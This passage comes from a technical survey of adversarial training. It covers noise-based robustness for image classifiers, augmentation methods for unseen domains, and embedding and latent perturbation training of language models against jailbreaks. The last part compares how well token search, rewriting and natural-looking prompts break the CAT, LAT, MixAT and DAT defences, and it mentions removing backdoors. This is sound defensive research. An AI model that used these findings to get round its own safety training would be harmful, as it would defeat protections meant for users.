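| AT-PR | 86.4 | 44.0 | 99.7 / 86.1 | 98.1 / 84.7 | 95.5 / 82.4 |

PGD training beats every noise-based method at every radius in the published scores. When scored over all test images, however, the noise-trained networks do about ten points better than the PGD-trained ones at a radius of 0.03, and PGD training overtakes uniform-noise training only between 0.08 and 0.1. Gaussian-noise training still does about as well as PGD training at 0.12, but with Gaussian test noise at that setting, PGD training leads 76.7% to 65.8%.

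Zhang, Wang and colleagues exclude images that the network misclassifies without noise, arguing that a consistently wrong prediction is not meaningful robustness. They suggest that Robey and colleagues made an evaluation mistake by including these images. But the measure in *Probabilistically Robust Learning* counts a prediction only if it matches the true label, so consistently wrong predictions don't raise the score. Both versions are useful, since the PRBench version shows how stable the correct predictions are and the other shows how often a deployed network would be right.

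PRBench's results are less favourable to tail-risk training than the original paper's. Networks trained on plain uniform noise classified about 89% of all test images correctly on at least 99% of draws, compared with 83% for tail-risk training and 82% for PGD training. Robey and colleagues had found training on uniform noise no better than training on clean images by this measure. Tail-risk training was also slow, taking 61 seconds per epoch, compared with 30 for PGD training and 3 for uniform noise. The tail-risk network had 33.5% accuracy under PGD-20, but this figure is misleading because the C&W attack reduced its accuracy to 0.0%.

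KL-PGD and AT-PR, at the bottom of the table, balance clean accuracy and robustness to noise better than PGD training does. KL-PGD finds its perturbations with the TRADES attack, then trains on them with ordinary cross-entropy. AT-PR runs PGD from several starting points and chooses the adversarial example surrounded by the largest region of errors, so that correcting it should remove as many errors as possible. KL-PGD does about as well as AT-PR and takes 27 seconds per epoch instead of 160.

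Noise training also generalised better. At a radius of 0.03, the gap in probabilistic robustness between training and test images was 4.8 points for uniform noise and 11.4 for PGD training. Zhang, Wang and colleagues offer a theoretical explanation. A slight change in the weights can shift the worst perturbation to a different place, which changes the training gradient abruptly. Averaging over a fixed noise distribution avoids these jumps, so their bound on the generalisation gap is smaller for noise training.

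### Probabilistic Adversarial Training

*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (PAT; Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) combines random sampling with an attack. PAT starts from a random image and repeatedly adds Gaussian noise and then takes a gradient step that moves the image closer to the original while raising the loss. This procedure, called Langevin dynamics, produces varied adversarial examples instead of searching for the single worst one. PAT then gives slightly less weight to the examples with the highest loss.

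The theory behind PAT starts from a lower bound on probabilistic robustness. A wrong prediction has a cross-entropy loss of at least log 2, or 0.69, so the probability of an error under random noise is at most the average loss divided by 0.69. For example, an average loss of 0.07 guarantees an error rate of at most about 10%.

Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir express their bound as a distance between two distributions, one concentrated near the original image and the other on images with high loss. The quantity they maximise equals a constant minus a multiple of the average loss under Gaussian noise, so maximising it is the same as minimising the objective of Gaussian augmentation. This is consistent with their convergence theorem, which shows that with exact weights and enough samples per image, the PAT gradient approaches the average gradient under that noise.

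In practice, PAT is much closer to adversarial training. It uses one adversarial example per image, so exact weights would put nearly all the emphasis on the easiest images in the batch. PAT instead uses weights proportional to exp(−βL), where L is the loss and β is typically 0.001. An example with a loss of 5 then gets only 0.5% less weight than one with a loss of 0.

The table compares PAT with PGD training. The last two columns give probabilistic robustness at two perturbation scales. All values are percentages.

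| Dataset and network | Training | Clean | PGD attack | 0.1 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | PGD | 82.0 | 45.8 | 95.3 | 77.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | PAT | 82.4 | 32.5 | 95.5 | 80.6 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-50-2 | PGD | 76.5 | 46.5 | 95.6 | 80.0 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-50-2 | PAT | 78.3 | 31.9 | 96.0 | 82.2 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | PGD | 54.5 | 22.5 | 89.3 | 46.9 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | PAT | 53.5 | 17.5 | 90.8 | 59.8 |
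| CIFAR-100, WRN-50-2 | PGD | 49.6 | 24.0 | 92.1 | 59.0 |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-50-2 | PAT | 50.0 | 17.3 | 92.3 | 67.1 |

PAT had the highest probabilistic robustness in every setting, but its lead was small. Even at the largest scale, where the lead was greatest, it beat the best competing method by only 0.3 to 3.5 points. Its accuracy under the PGD attack was also 5 to 15 points lower than that of PGD training. PAT is therefore a poor choice where attackers are likely, but it may be a good one where strong random noise is the main concern.

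The contribution of the weights is uncertain. On CIFAR-100, removing them lowered probabilistic robustness at the largest scale by 3.1 points for the wide network but made no difference for ResNet-18. If β was 0.001 in these runs, such a small change in the weights would hardly explain a three-point gain. The results also include no measure of variation across repeated runs.

The comparison also lacks a network trained on plain Gaussian noise, the method that directly minimises PAT's theoretical objective. In PRBench, Gaussian-noise training gave clean accuracy about ten points higher than PGD training, so such a network could well beat PAT at moderate noise levels when the score includes all test images.

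## Adding gradient-perturbed examples to reach unseen domains

A domain is a population of inputs with a common origin or style, such as scanned digits or photographed house numbers. Single-source domain generalisation means training a network on one domain so that it also works on others it has never seen. It is harder than domain adaptation, where training can use some examples from the target domain.

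Adversarial data augmentation perturbs source images to raise the network's loss, then adds the perturbed copies to the training set with their original labels. The best-known version, which later papers call ADA, comes from Volpi, Namkoong and colleagues (2018), in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Adversarial Data Augmentation*.

PGD training replaces each image with a perturbed copy, uses that copy for one weight update and discards it. ADA adds the copy to the training set alongside the original and trains on both from then on. PGD training also clips every perturbation to a fixed radius, whereas ADA subtracts from the loss a penalty that grows with distance, so an image can move a long way if its loss rises fast enough. ADA measures this distance in the network's features, the outputs of its last hidden layer, instead of in pixels. Adding colour to a greyscale digit changes many pixel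 values a lot, but it should change the features little if they mainly describe the digit's shape.

### The penalised objective

Volpi and colleagues start from a worst case over whole distributions. If P₀ is the source distribution, training should minimise

max E[L(θ, x, y)] over all distributions P with D(P, P₀) ≤ ρ,

where the expectation is over examples drawn from P. D is a Wasserstein distance, the lowest average cost of turning one distribution into the other by moving examples. Moving an image from x to x′ costs ½‖z(x′) − z(x)‖₂², where z(x) is the feature vector, and changing a label costs infinitely much. The limit ρ applies to the average cost, so the worst distribution may move some images far and leave others alone.

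Searching over all distributions is intractable, so the method replaces the limit with a penalty of weight γ. A duality result then splits the problem into a separate search for each source image:

max L(θ, x′, y) − (γ/2)‖z(x′) − z(x)‖₂² over x′.

If the loss rises by g for each unit of feature distance d, then gd − γd²/2 is largest at d = g/γ. With g = 2, the image moves 2 units when γ = 1 and 0.2 units when γ = 10.

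At the peak, the gain minus the penalty is g²/(2γ). For large γ, the method therefore approximately minimizes the ordinary loss plus 1/(2γ) times the squared length of its gradient with respect to the features. (The paper's theorem omits the factor of 2, but its proof includes it.) The added term is largest for images that the network gets wrong or is unsure about.

### The training loop

For the digit experiments, the procedure is as follows:

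1. Train the network on the current dataset for 100 weight updates.
2. Draw a sample of images from the dataset and move each one by 15 ascent steps, x′ ← x′ + η∇ₓ[L(θ, x′, y) − (γ/2)‖z(x′) − z(x)‖₂²], with η = 1.
3. Append the final images to the dataset with their original labels.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 for K rounds, then continue training on the enlarged dataset.

The ascent step size η multiplies the gradient, not its sign, so images with small gradients barely move. The penalty weight γ determines where the ascent would settle, while η and the number of steps determine whether it gets there. In the one-dimensional example, if the feature is a pixel value, each step changes d by η(g − γd). With η = 1, one step reaches the peak if γ = 1. If γ = 0.01, the peak is at 100g, but 15 steps reach only about 14g. If γ = 10, each step overshoots the peak by more than the last.

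Later rounds can perturb images that earlier rounds already perturbed, with the penalty measured from the new starting point. Images can therefore drift further from the source with each round, unlike in PGD training.

### Digits and street scenes

Volpi and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on 10,000 MNIST digits and tested it on four other domains: SVHN (house numbers), MNIST-M (MNIST digits on coloured backgrounds), SYN (computer-generated digits) and USPS (digits scanned from post). The table gives accuracy in per cent with γ = 1.

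| Training | SVHN | MNIST-M | SYN | USPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST only | 28.3 | 54.8 | 40.6 | 78.9 |
| ADA, 1 round | 28.4 | 55.7 | 41.8 | 77.8 |
| ADA, 2 rounds | 30.6 | 57.9 | 43.1 | 77.2 |
| ADA, 4 rounds | 33.5 | 58.4 | 44.1 | 76.8 |

Four rounds added 3.5 to 5.2 points on three domains and lost 2.1 points on USPS, the domain most like MNIST. Standard deviations across runs were mostly 1 to 3 points.

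The penalty weight γ made little difference. As γ varied from 0.000001 to 10,000, SVHN accuracy after four rounds stayed between 30.4% and 34.6%, with no clear trend. Volpi and colleagues welcomed this because nobody can tune γ properly without data from the target domain. But it also suggests that γ had little control over how far the images moved. At the smallest values, the number and size of the ascent steps probably limited this movement instead.

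Volpi and colleagues also found that measuring distance in features worked better than in pixels, though they compared the two at only one setting, with γ = 10,000 and one round. To avoid choosing γ, they trained seven networks with different values and used the most confident one for each test image. This raised accuracy further, except on USPS.

The second experiment used SYNTHIA, a set of computer-generated driving scenes, and trained networks to label every pixel as road, car, building and so on. The score was mean intersection over union, which divides the overlap between the predicted and true regions of each class by their combined area, then averages over classes. Networks trained on highway scenes in one set of conditions were tested in two towns under five conditions. ADA raised their average score by 3.5 to 8.6 points, with the largest gain for networks trained on night scenes,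 from 13.1% to 21.8%. However, when the training scenes came from a New York-like city in spring, ADA lowered the average from 20.2% to 17.9%.

ADA's gains on highway scenes are smaller against a stronger baseline. In *Learning to Learn Single Domain Generalization*, Qiao, Zhao and Peng (2020) repeated part of this experiment with a similar network. Ordinary training on spring highway scenes scored 35.0% in their tests, compared with 16.0% in the original paper, and ADA added 1.8 points instead of 7.3. The gains for dawn and fog were below 1.5 points.

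### M-ADA and larger shifts

Qiao and colleagues argued that the feature penalty keeps ADA's images too close to the source. Their method, M-ADA, adds a term that rewards images for looking unfamiliar. It first trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it, on the source images. The autoencoder reconstructs unfamiliar images poorly, so its error serves as a learned measure of distance from the source domain. The ascent steps then maximise

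L(θ, x′, y) − (α/2)‖z(x′) − z(x)‖₂² + β‖x′ − V(x′)‖₂²,

where V(x′) is the reconstruction. The second term holds the features in place, while the third pushes the pixels away from anything typical of the source.

M-ADA also changes how the network learns from these images, using meta-learning to simulate the move to a new domain during training. It takes a trial weight step on the source images and measures the resulting loss on each perturbed set. It then updates the original weights to reduce both the source loss and the losses measured after the trial step. This favours weights for which a training step on the source images also improves performance on the perturbed sets.

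On the four digit domains, average accuracy was 49.3% for ordinary training, 54.6% for ADA and 59.5% for M-ADA. Removing the reconstruction term lowered M-ADA's accuracy by 4.1 points, while removing either the feature penalty or the meta-learning step lowered it by less than 1 point. Most of the gain over ADA therefore came from pushing images further away. Qiao and colleagues chose β and the number of rounds for the best accuracy, apparently on the same digit domains, so M-ADA's reported accuracy may be slightly too high.

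Accuracy peaked at three rounds and then fell, so there is a limit to how far the images can usefully move. Peng, Qiao and Zhao (2021), in *Out-of-Domain Generalization from a Single Source*, suggested that too many rounds break the link between an image and its label. They replaced the autoencoder with random noise in the network's hidden layers, and trained a small additional network to set the mean and spread of that noise and to mix and soften the labels to match. They reported a further gain of 1.8% in average digit accuracy.

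### AdvProp

Adversarial examples can also improve accuracy on the original domain. In *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019) trained ImageNet networks on both clean images and PGD examples. They suspected that earlier attempts had lost clean accuracy because of batch normalisation, which relies on the mean and variance of each batch. These differ between clean and adversarial images, so shared statistics fit neither group well.

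AdvProp keeps two sets of normalisation layers, one for clean images and one for adversarial images, and shares all the other weights. At test time it uses only the clean set. With five ascent steps and a radius of 4/255, it raised the accuracy of EfficientNet-B7, a large convolutional network, from 84.5% to 85.2%. On a ResNet-50, mixing clean and adversarial images without separate normalisation layers lowered accuracy by 3.2 points, while AdvProp raised it by 0.4 points.

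Separate statistics matter less for clean accuracy in some large networks. EfficientNet-B7 already reached 85.1% with mixed training that didn't use them. Separate statistics still helped on unusual images. They raised accuracy from 25.1% to 26.6% on Stylized-ImageNet, where style transfer replaces the texture of photographs, and from 40.4% to 44.7% on ImageNet-A, a collection of difficult natural photographs.

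With k ascent steps, AdvProp takes k + 2 passes per image instead of one, so five steps take seven passes. In *Fast AdvProp*, Mei, Han and colleagues (2022) used a ResNet-50 to test versions that need less computation. Fast AdvProp perturbs only a fifth of the images and reuses the attack's backward pass, as free adversarial training does. The table gives accuracy in per cent, including on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, cartoons and other renditions of ImageNet classes.

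| Training | Relative cost | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | Stylized-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 1 | 76.2 | 36.3 | 7.8 |
| AdvProp, 5 steps | 7 | 77.0 | 42.3 | 12.0 |
| AdvProp, 1 step | 3 | 77.5 | 39.5 | 8.6 |
| AdvProp, 5 steps, shorter run | 1 | 66.8 | 31.7 | 8.6 |
| AdvProp, 1 step, shorter run | 1 | 73.9 | 36.5 | 9.3 |
| Fast AdvProp | 1 | 76.5 | 38.2 | 8.3 |

One ascent step was enough to improve ordinary accuracy, but five steps gave larger gains on images in a different style. Under a fixed training budget, both versions reduced ordinary accuracy overall, because the shorter runs lost more than the adversarial examples added. Fast AdvProp avoided that loss, though its gains were small.

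### Can nearby perturbations stand in for a new domain?

ADA's theory covers distributions within a certain feature distance of the source. Applying it to a real domain requires showing that the domain lies within that distance, which is impossible without data from the domain. The distance is also measured in the features of the network being trained, which may map an unfamiliar domain far from the source even if a person sees the same objects in both. And since training finds only approximate maxima, even a domain within the distance has no firm guarantee.

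The direction of a shift matters as well as its size. Gradient ascent changes whatever raises the current network's loss most, while a new camera, season or drawing style changes images in ways unrelated to the network's weaknesses. Consistent with this, the method did not help on USPS, even though USPS is the closest of the four digit domains to MNIST. Volpi and colleagues suggest that the search never explored images like those in USPS because it targets the worst case.

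M-ADA's ablation also weakens the original argument. Removing the feature penalty lowered performance by only 0.8 points, but it should have done serious harm if staying close in feature space were what made the perturbed images realistic. The perturbed images may instead work as a general regulariser that discourages the network from relying on details specific to the source. AdvProp is consistent with this explanation, since its perturbations of at most 4/255 improved accuracy on paintings and cartoons despite looking nothing like either.

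A few real examples from the target domain can improve accuracy more than gradient-perturbed ones. Qiao and colleagues trained M-ADA on MNIST and then fine-tuned it on seven labelled SVHN images per digit, and accuracy on SVHN rose 19.7 points, from 36.6% to 56.3%. In their main experiment, which used no target images, M-ADA's accuracy on SVHN was 14.7 points higher than that of ordinary training.

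Recent papers also raise doubts about creating new domains for training. *Adversarial Domain Prompt Tuning and Generation for Single Domain Generalization* (2026) argues that domains built by augmentation cannot cover arbitrary styles far from the source. *Pseudo Multi-Source Domain Generalization* (2025) describes methods that generate new domains as often unstable and resource-intensive, and instead treats each ordinary augmentation as a separate training domain.

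### Comparison with random and hand-designed augmentation

*Adversarial Data Augmentation for Single Domain Generalization via Lyapunov Exponent-Guided Optimization* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared many methods on three harder benchmarks, all with an 18-layer residual network. PACS has 7 classes in four styles (photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches). OfficeHome has 65 classes of everyday objects in four styles, and DomainNet has 345 classes in six styles. The table gives average accuracy on unseen domains in per cent.

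| Training | PACS | OfficeHome | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source images only | 57.8 | 43.6 | 23.8 |
| ADA | 61.1 | 44.8 | 24.3 |
| ME-ADA | 60.2 | 45.4 | 24.6 |
| RandConv | 62.7 | 44.1 | – |
| RandAugment | – | – | 26.3 |
| AugMix | – | – | 26.5 |
| AdvST | 67.1 | 52.6 | 27.2 |

ME-ADA is a successor to ADA that also rewards uncertain predictions. RandConv changes the texture of images by passing them through random filters. RandAugment applies randomly chosen operations such as rotation and contrast changes.

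ADA beat ordinary training on all three benchmarks, but by only 0.5 points on DomainNet, where both random methods gained more than 2.5 points. On DomainNet's sketches, ADA lowered accuracy from 26.3% to 24.8%. The random methods had no such advantage over ADA on OfficeHome, where RandConv did slightly worse.

AdvST did best because its adversary searches over the settings of standard image transformations, such as how strongly to apply each one. It keeps the penalty on feature distance, and the resulting images differ from the source in ways a real domain might. But RandAugment, which uses no adversary, achieved about three quarters of AdvST's gain over ordinary training on DomainNet. This suggests that most of the benefit comes from the transformations and a smaller part from choosing them adversarially.

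Small gaps in these results deserve little weight. ADA has nearly the same average on PACS in two of the paper's tables, 61.1% and 61.6%, but very different results for individual source domains. With photographs as the source, its accuracy is 52.4% in one and 40.7% in the other. The training schedule can also matter more than the augmentation. Zhang, Chen and colleagues developed a rule that lowers the learning rate when training becomes more sensitive to small changes in the weights. On OfficeHome, the rule added 5.2 points to ADA, while ADA added only 1.2 to ordinary training.

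*Dealing with the Evil Twins* (Cho and Chunara, 2025) reports a much larger advantage for random augmentation on digits. RandAugment averaged 71.8% on the four unseen digit domains, compared with 54.6% for ADA and 59.5% for M-ADA. The two adversarial results match the figures in M-ADA's original paper to the second decimal, so they were probably copied rather than rerun, and the networks may have differed. Still, a 12-point gap is hard to dismiss. RandAugment's colour and contrast operations resemble the differences between MNIST and the other digit sets, so it builds in useful prior information that gradient ascent lacks.

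That advantage disappears when the operations suit the task less well. On PACS with photographs as the source, RandAugment reached 49.5%, slightly below ADA's 50.9% and M-ADA's 51.0%. On OfficeHome, it lowered accuracy to 50.0%, from 53.9% with ordinary training.

Cho and Chunara blame conflicts between augmentations, where learning from one transformed image undoes what the network learned from another. They trained a network on MNIST digits rotated by 45 degrees, then retrained it on digits rotated 45 degrees the other way. Accuracy on the first rotation fell to 25.2%. To counter this, they periodically average the current weights with an earlier snapshot, but only for the 80% of weights that have changed most. With this averaging, random augmentation reached 78.9% on digits, 58.4% on PACS and 59.5% on OfficeHome, without any ascent steps. They did not test ADA with the same averaging,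 so we can't tell how much of the remaining gap comes from the choice of images.

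## Perturbing the embeddings of language models

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Gradient ascent can't change a token slightly, the way it can change a pixel's brightness, because the number that identifies each token is only a label. Tokens 500 and 501 may have nothing in common.

The model first replaces each token with its embedding, a list of up to several thousand numbers that it learned in training. The loss has a gradient with respect to these numbers. But a small step along the gradient usually leads to a point that isn't the embedding of any token, and rounding to the nearest token gives back the original one.

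One substitute is to search over tokens directly, trying many edits and keeping those that raise the loss. This is slow, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁰ different sequences of 20 tokens. The other is to perturb the embeddings themselves, or the activations that later layers compute from them. PGD then works much as it does on images, but the resulting inputs don't correspond to text that anyone could type. For a chat model, training on these perturbations is useful only if the robustness carries over to real text.

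### FreeLB

*FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) perturbed embeddings to improve language models' accuracy, not their security. It avoided editing the text because replacing a word can change a sentence's meaning and make its label wrong.

For a batch with embeddings X, FreeLB runs K ascent steps as follows:

1. Draw a random perturbation δ and set a running total of weight gradients to zero.
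2. Run one forward and one backward pass at X + δ, which gives the gradients for both the weights and δ.
3. Add 1/K of the weight gradient to the running total.
4. Move δ a distance α along its own gradient, and shorten it if its Euclidean length exceeds ε.
5. After K passes through steps 2 to 4, update the weights once, using the total.

PGD training uses only the weight gradient at the final perturbed point, whereas FreeLB averages the weight gradients from all its passes. Unlike free adversarial training, FreeLB updates the weights only after the last pass.

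FreeLB's weight update never uses the result of the last ascent step. With K = 2 ascent steps, the setting for five of the nine tasks with published settings, half of the weight gradient is computed on embeddings with random noise added, and half on the same embeddings after one gradient step. On SST-2, a sentiment task, the noise has a length of about 0.35 and the gradient step a length of 0.1. But for 20 tokens with 1,024 numbers each, a linear approximation predicts that the noise typically shifts the loss only about a fortieth as much as the gradient step, because the effects of random changes mostly cancel. FreeLB with K = 2 is therefore close to training on an equal mixture of clean and one-step examples.

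On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, FreeLB raised the overall test scores of two leading text classifiers at the time, BERT-base from 78.3 to 79.4 and RoBERTa-large from 88.5 to 88.8. The next table gives development-set scores for the RoBERTa-large networks whose robustness Zhu and colleagues compared. The tasks are to judge whether one sentence follows from another (RTE), whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA), and whether two sentences mean the same (MRPC).

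| Training | RTE | CoLA | MRPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | 86.7 | 69.9 | 91.7 |
| PGD | 87.4 | 70.8 | 91.2 |
| FreeLB | 89.2 | 71.4 | 91.2 |

Some of FreeLB's gain depends on how it handles dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. Using the same dropout pattern for all K steps raised the median CoLA score over five runs from 69.3 to 71.1. The median without perturbations was 67.6.

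Zhu and colleagues did not compare FreeLB with one-step training or with random noise alone, so their results don't show how much the extra ascent steps added. They measured robustness only against embedding perturbations, not edited text.

### Continuous adversarial training

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is an input that gets a harmful answer anyway. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, used embedding perturbations to train against jailbreaks. Their method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), looks for a perturbation δ that makes a particular harmful answer more likely, whereas an attack on an image classifier usually accepts any error. For a harmful request x with refusal y and harmful answer ŷ, training minimises

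−½ log p(y | x + δ) + ½ log p(ŷ | x + δ) − log p(y′ | x′),

where x′ and y′ are a prompt and reply from an ordinary conversation. The first term makes the refusal more likely and the second makes the harmful answer less likely. The third preserves helpfulness, since a model could satisfy the other two by refusing everything. Seven of every eight training examples are ordinary conversations. The second term could fall without limit, so CAT uses thresholds to stop it and the first term from dominating.

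The attack takes ten signed steps, each of size 0.001 for the two smaller models and 0.0001 for the three 7-billion-parameter models. It keeps each token's perturbation inside an ℓ2 ball whose radius is a fraction of the average embedding length. That fraction is 0.05 or 0.075 for the larger models. For the smaller ones, it is 0.1 in the paper's main text but 0.3 in its table of CAT settings.

A variant called CAPO does not need ordinary conversations in its training data. It takes the log-probability of the refusal minus that of the harmful answer for the model under attack, then subtracts the same difference for the original model without an attack. If h is the result, the loss is (h − 1/(2β))². With β = 0.25, the loss is lowest at h = 2, so training stops raising the odds of the refusal over the harmful answer once they are about seven times the original model's. This limit keeps the model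 from learning to refuse everything.

The next table gives the percentage of 40 harmful requests on which each class of text attack succeeded. MT-Bench scores the quality of ordinary replies out of 10.

| Model | Training | Token search | Evolutionary search | Rewriting by another model | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | original | 75.0 | 60.0 | 87.5 | 7.28 |
| Zephyr-7B | CAT | 5.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 5.51 |
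| Mistral-7B | original | 87.5 | 65.0 | 90.0 | 6.74 |
| Mistral-7B | CAT | 17.5 | 0.0 | 77.5 | 5.81 |
| Phi-3-Mini | original | 25.0 | 12.5 | 40.0 | 8.14 |
| Phi-3-Mini | CAT | 5.0 | 2.5 | 40.0 | 7.39 |
| Phi-3-Mini | CAPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 7.53 |

CAT greatly reduced the success of token search on every model but did little or nothing against rewriting on two of them. The perturbations were necessary for these gains. Without them, the CAPO loss changed the success of token search by only 2.5 points, or one request in 40, on each of two models.

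### What training on discrete attacks costs

R2D2, the main earlier method, trains on the results of a token search. Each search takes 2,565 forward and 5 backward passes, while CAT uses ten of each. Over a full training run, R2D2 used about 700 times as many passes as CAT and 299 times as many as CAPO.

The difference in training cost is much smaller than the difference in passes. *MixAT* (2025), which introduces a later method, puts the cost of training Zephyr-7B at $192 for R2D2 (128 GPU-hours) and $20 for CAT (about 13 GPU-hours). Counting passes exaggerates the gap because most of R2D2's are forward passes, which take less compute than backward passes, and because a GPU can process many candidate edits together.

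### Latent adversarial training

Latent adversarial training (LAT) perturbs activations inside the model. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) reasoned that these activations represent more abstract concepts than embeddings do, so training on perturbed activations might remove a harmful behaviour more thoroughly. They perturbed the residual stream, the set of vectors that each layer reads and adds to, at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30. They perturbed only the prompt's token positions and gave each layer its own ℓ2 limit, chosen by a search over settings.

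PGD looks for perturbations that minimise

−log p(ŷ | x, δ) − log(1 − p(y | x, δ)),

which makes the harmful answer more likely and the refusal less likely. The model then trains on the same loss with y and ŷ swapped. To preserve helpfulness, Sheshadri and colleagues trained Llama-2 on ordinary conversations as well. For Llama-3 they instead penalised differences from the original model's predictions on such conversations, which generally worked better.

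LAT's penalty on the harmful answer weakens as that answer becomes unlikely. When the answer has a probability of 1%, the penalty reduces its log-probability about a hundredth as strongly as CAT's unweighted term would. Xhonneux and colleagues tried this form of penalty and could not find a model that was both robust and useful. The same form worked for Sheshadri and colleagues, so it was probably not the only problem.

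The next table gives results for Llama-3-8B as percentages. Those for the trained models are averages over three runs. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Training | Token search | Rewriting by another model | Tampering with the start of the reply | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 19.7 | 8.9 | 48.8 | 63.8 |
| Refusal training | 3.9 | 14.3 | 13.5 | 63.9 |
| Refusal training with embedding and latent attacks | 0.9 | 3.3 | 6.8 | 61.3 |

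The last row combines LAT with embedding perturbations, so it doesn't isolate LAT's contribution. On Llama-2, embedding perturbations alone reduced the success rate of token search attacks to 1.9% and of rewriting attacks to 3.0%.

Success rates also depend heavily on the automatic grader used to classify answers as harmful. Rewriting had a 54.0% success rate against the original Llama-3 under a second grader, compared with 8.9% under the first, although both graders ranked the training methods similarly.

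The combined method took nine times as many passes as refusal training, which suggests a modest number of ascent steps per example. On Llama-2, R2D2 took about 730 times as many passes as the combined method but only about 36 times as many GPU-hours.

LAT also helped remove backdoors whose triggers the researchers did not know, and made it harder to restore knowledge that training had removed. After retraining on two examples, models recovered an average of 75% of the lost performance without LAT and 60% with it.

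### Does robustness to vector perturbations carry over to text?

The perturbation ball used in CAT contains almost no real text. If the embeddings of two unrelated tokens have equal length and are nearly at right angles, they are about 1.4 embedding lengths apart, while CAT's largest radius is 0.3 embedding lengths. A token of the same length would need a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the original token to lie inside the ball. Even perfect robustness within the ball would therefore not guarantee that the model resists a single changed word, so any protection against text attacks has to come from generalisation beyond the ball.

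Training on embeddings greatly reduced the success of token search, which is evidence of such generalisation. Xhonneux and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.99 between models' losses under embedding attacks and token search. The correlation is weak evidence by itself, because its reported p-value of 0.0075 implies a sample of only four models.

Later tests with other kinds of text attack were much less favourable. *MixAT* ran seven kinds of test, including direct requests and paraphrases, on 40 harmful requests and counted a request as broken if any test succeeded. The table gives percentages for some of the models. The last column is the share answered from XSTest, a set of 250 harmless requests designed to detect excessive refusal.

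| Model | Training | Token search | Any attack | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | original | 85.0 | 100.0 | 98.8 |
| Zephyr-7B | CAT, released model | 5.0 | 70.0 | 50.8 |
| Zephyr-7B | paraphrases only | 55.0 | 77.5 | 94.0 |
| Zephyr-7B | MixAT | 12.5 | 15.0 | 74.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | original | 47.5 | 90.0 | 98.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | CAT, retrained | 7.5 | 82.5 | 48.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | LAT, released model | 0.0 | 40.0 | 63.6 |
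| Llama-3-8B | LAT, retrained | 17.5 | 67.5 | 84.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | MixAT | 22.5 | 25.0 | 40.0 |

The released CAT version of Zephyr-7B failed on 42.5% of requests rewritten by another model, compared with 10% in the original paper. The released LAT model resisted attacks much better than a version retrained with the public code. But the retrained version answered more harmless requests, so the two models balanced safety and helpfulness differently.

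MixAT paraphrases some of the harmful requests before perturbing their embeddings, so that the search starts from varied real text. It outperforms training only on paraphrases, which shows that the embedding perturbations also help. The perturbations have to be updated as the model changes during training. Computing all of them in advance on the original Llama-3 raised the any-attack rate from 25% to 52.5%.

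In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) found that even MixAT fails against natural-looking prompts. They used a diffusion language model, which can fill in a prompt to match a given answer, to generate prompts likely to elicit harmful replies. Their defence, distributional adversarial training (DAT), applies CAT to 16 such prompts for each harmful behaviour. The table gives attack success on Llama-3-8B in per cent.

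| Training | Token search | Many random variations | Natural-looking prompts | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39 | 99 | 98 | 100 |
| CAT | 4 | 0 | 88 | 88 |
| LAT | 9 | 0 | 94 | 94 |
| MixAT with token search | 4 | 2 | 77 | 77 |
| Generated prompts only | 20 | 88 | 23 | 88 |
| DAT | 8 | 0 | 32 | 36 |

Embedding perturbations and varied text protect against different attacks. Training only on generated prompts left the model open to random variations. CAT stopped those but did little against natural-looking prompts. DAT is the only method in the table that does fairly well against both.

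However, DAT's lead over the other methods comes almost entirely from natural-looking prompts, and it was trained on prompts from the same kind of generator, though for different harmful requests. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) describes adversarial training as strengthening models against the types of attack used in training. A new class of attack could expose a gap in DAT, as natural-looking prompts did in MixAT. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) gives a more general reason for caution, because the researchers fully or substantially broke 12 well-known defences by choosing an attack to suit each one.

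Robustness to attacks on the embeddings themselves is also limited. Xhonneux and colleagues found that embedding attacks with no limit on the size of the perturbation broke all of their models. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports the same for every defence it tested, and found that successful attacks barely changed the length or direction of the embeddings. Comparing the defences therefore required restricting the attacker, for example to changing only 112 of the 3,584 numbers in each embedding. This weakness matters most for models with public weights, because users of a hosted chat service can normally send only text.

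### Fewer steps and random noise

Xhonneux and colleagues also trained Gemma-2B using CAPO with a single ascent step equal in length to the radius. Token search then succeeded on 7.5% of requests, compared with 17.5% after ten-step training and 70% for the original model. The difference between one step and ten is only four requests out of 40. One-step training lowered MMLU by 2.5 points and ten-step training by 1.4.

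This is the opposite of what happened to the FGSM-trained CIFAR-10 networks, which lost all robustness to stronger attacks. But it is a single experiment with one model and one class of attack, and it did not include rewriting, the class that most often defeats CAT.

DAT limits the attack only by the number of steps, not by a radius. Hu and colleagues varied that number together with the weight on preserving the original model's behaviour. DAT was more robust to natural-looking prompts than CAT at similar levels of helpfulness, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of steps.

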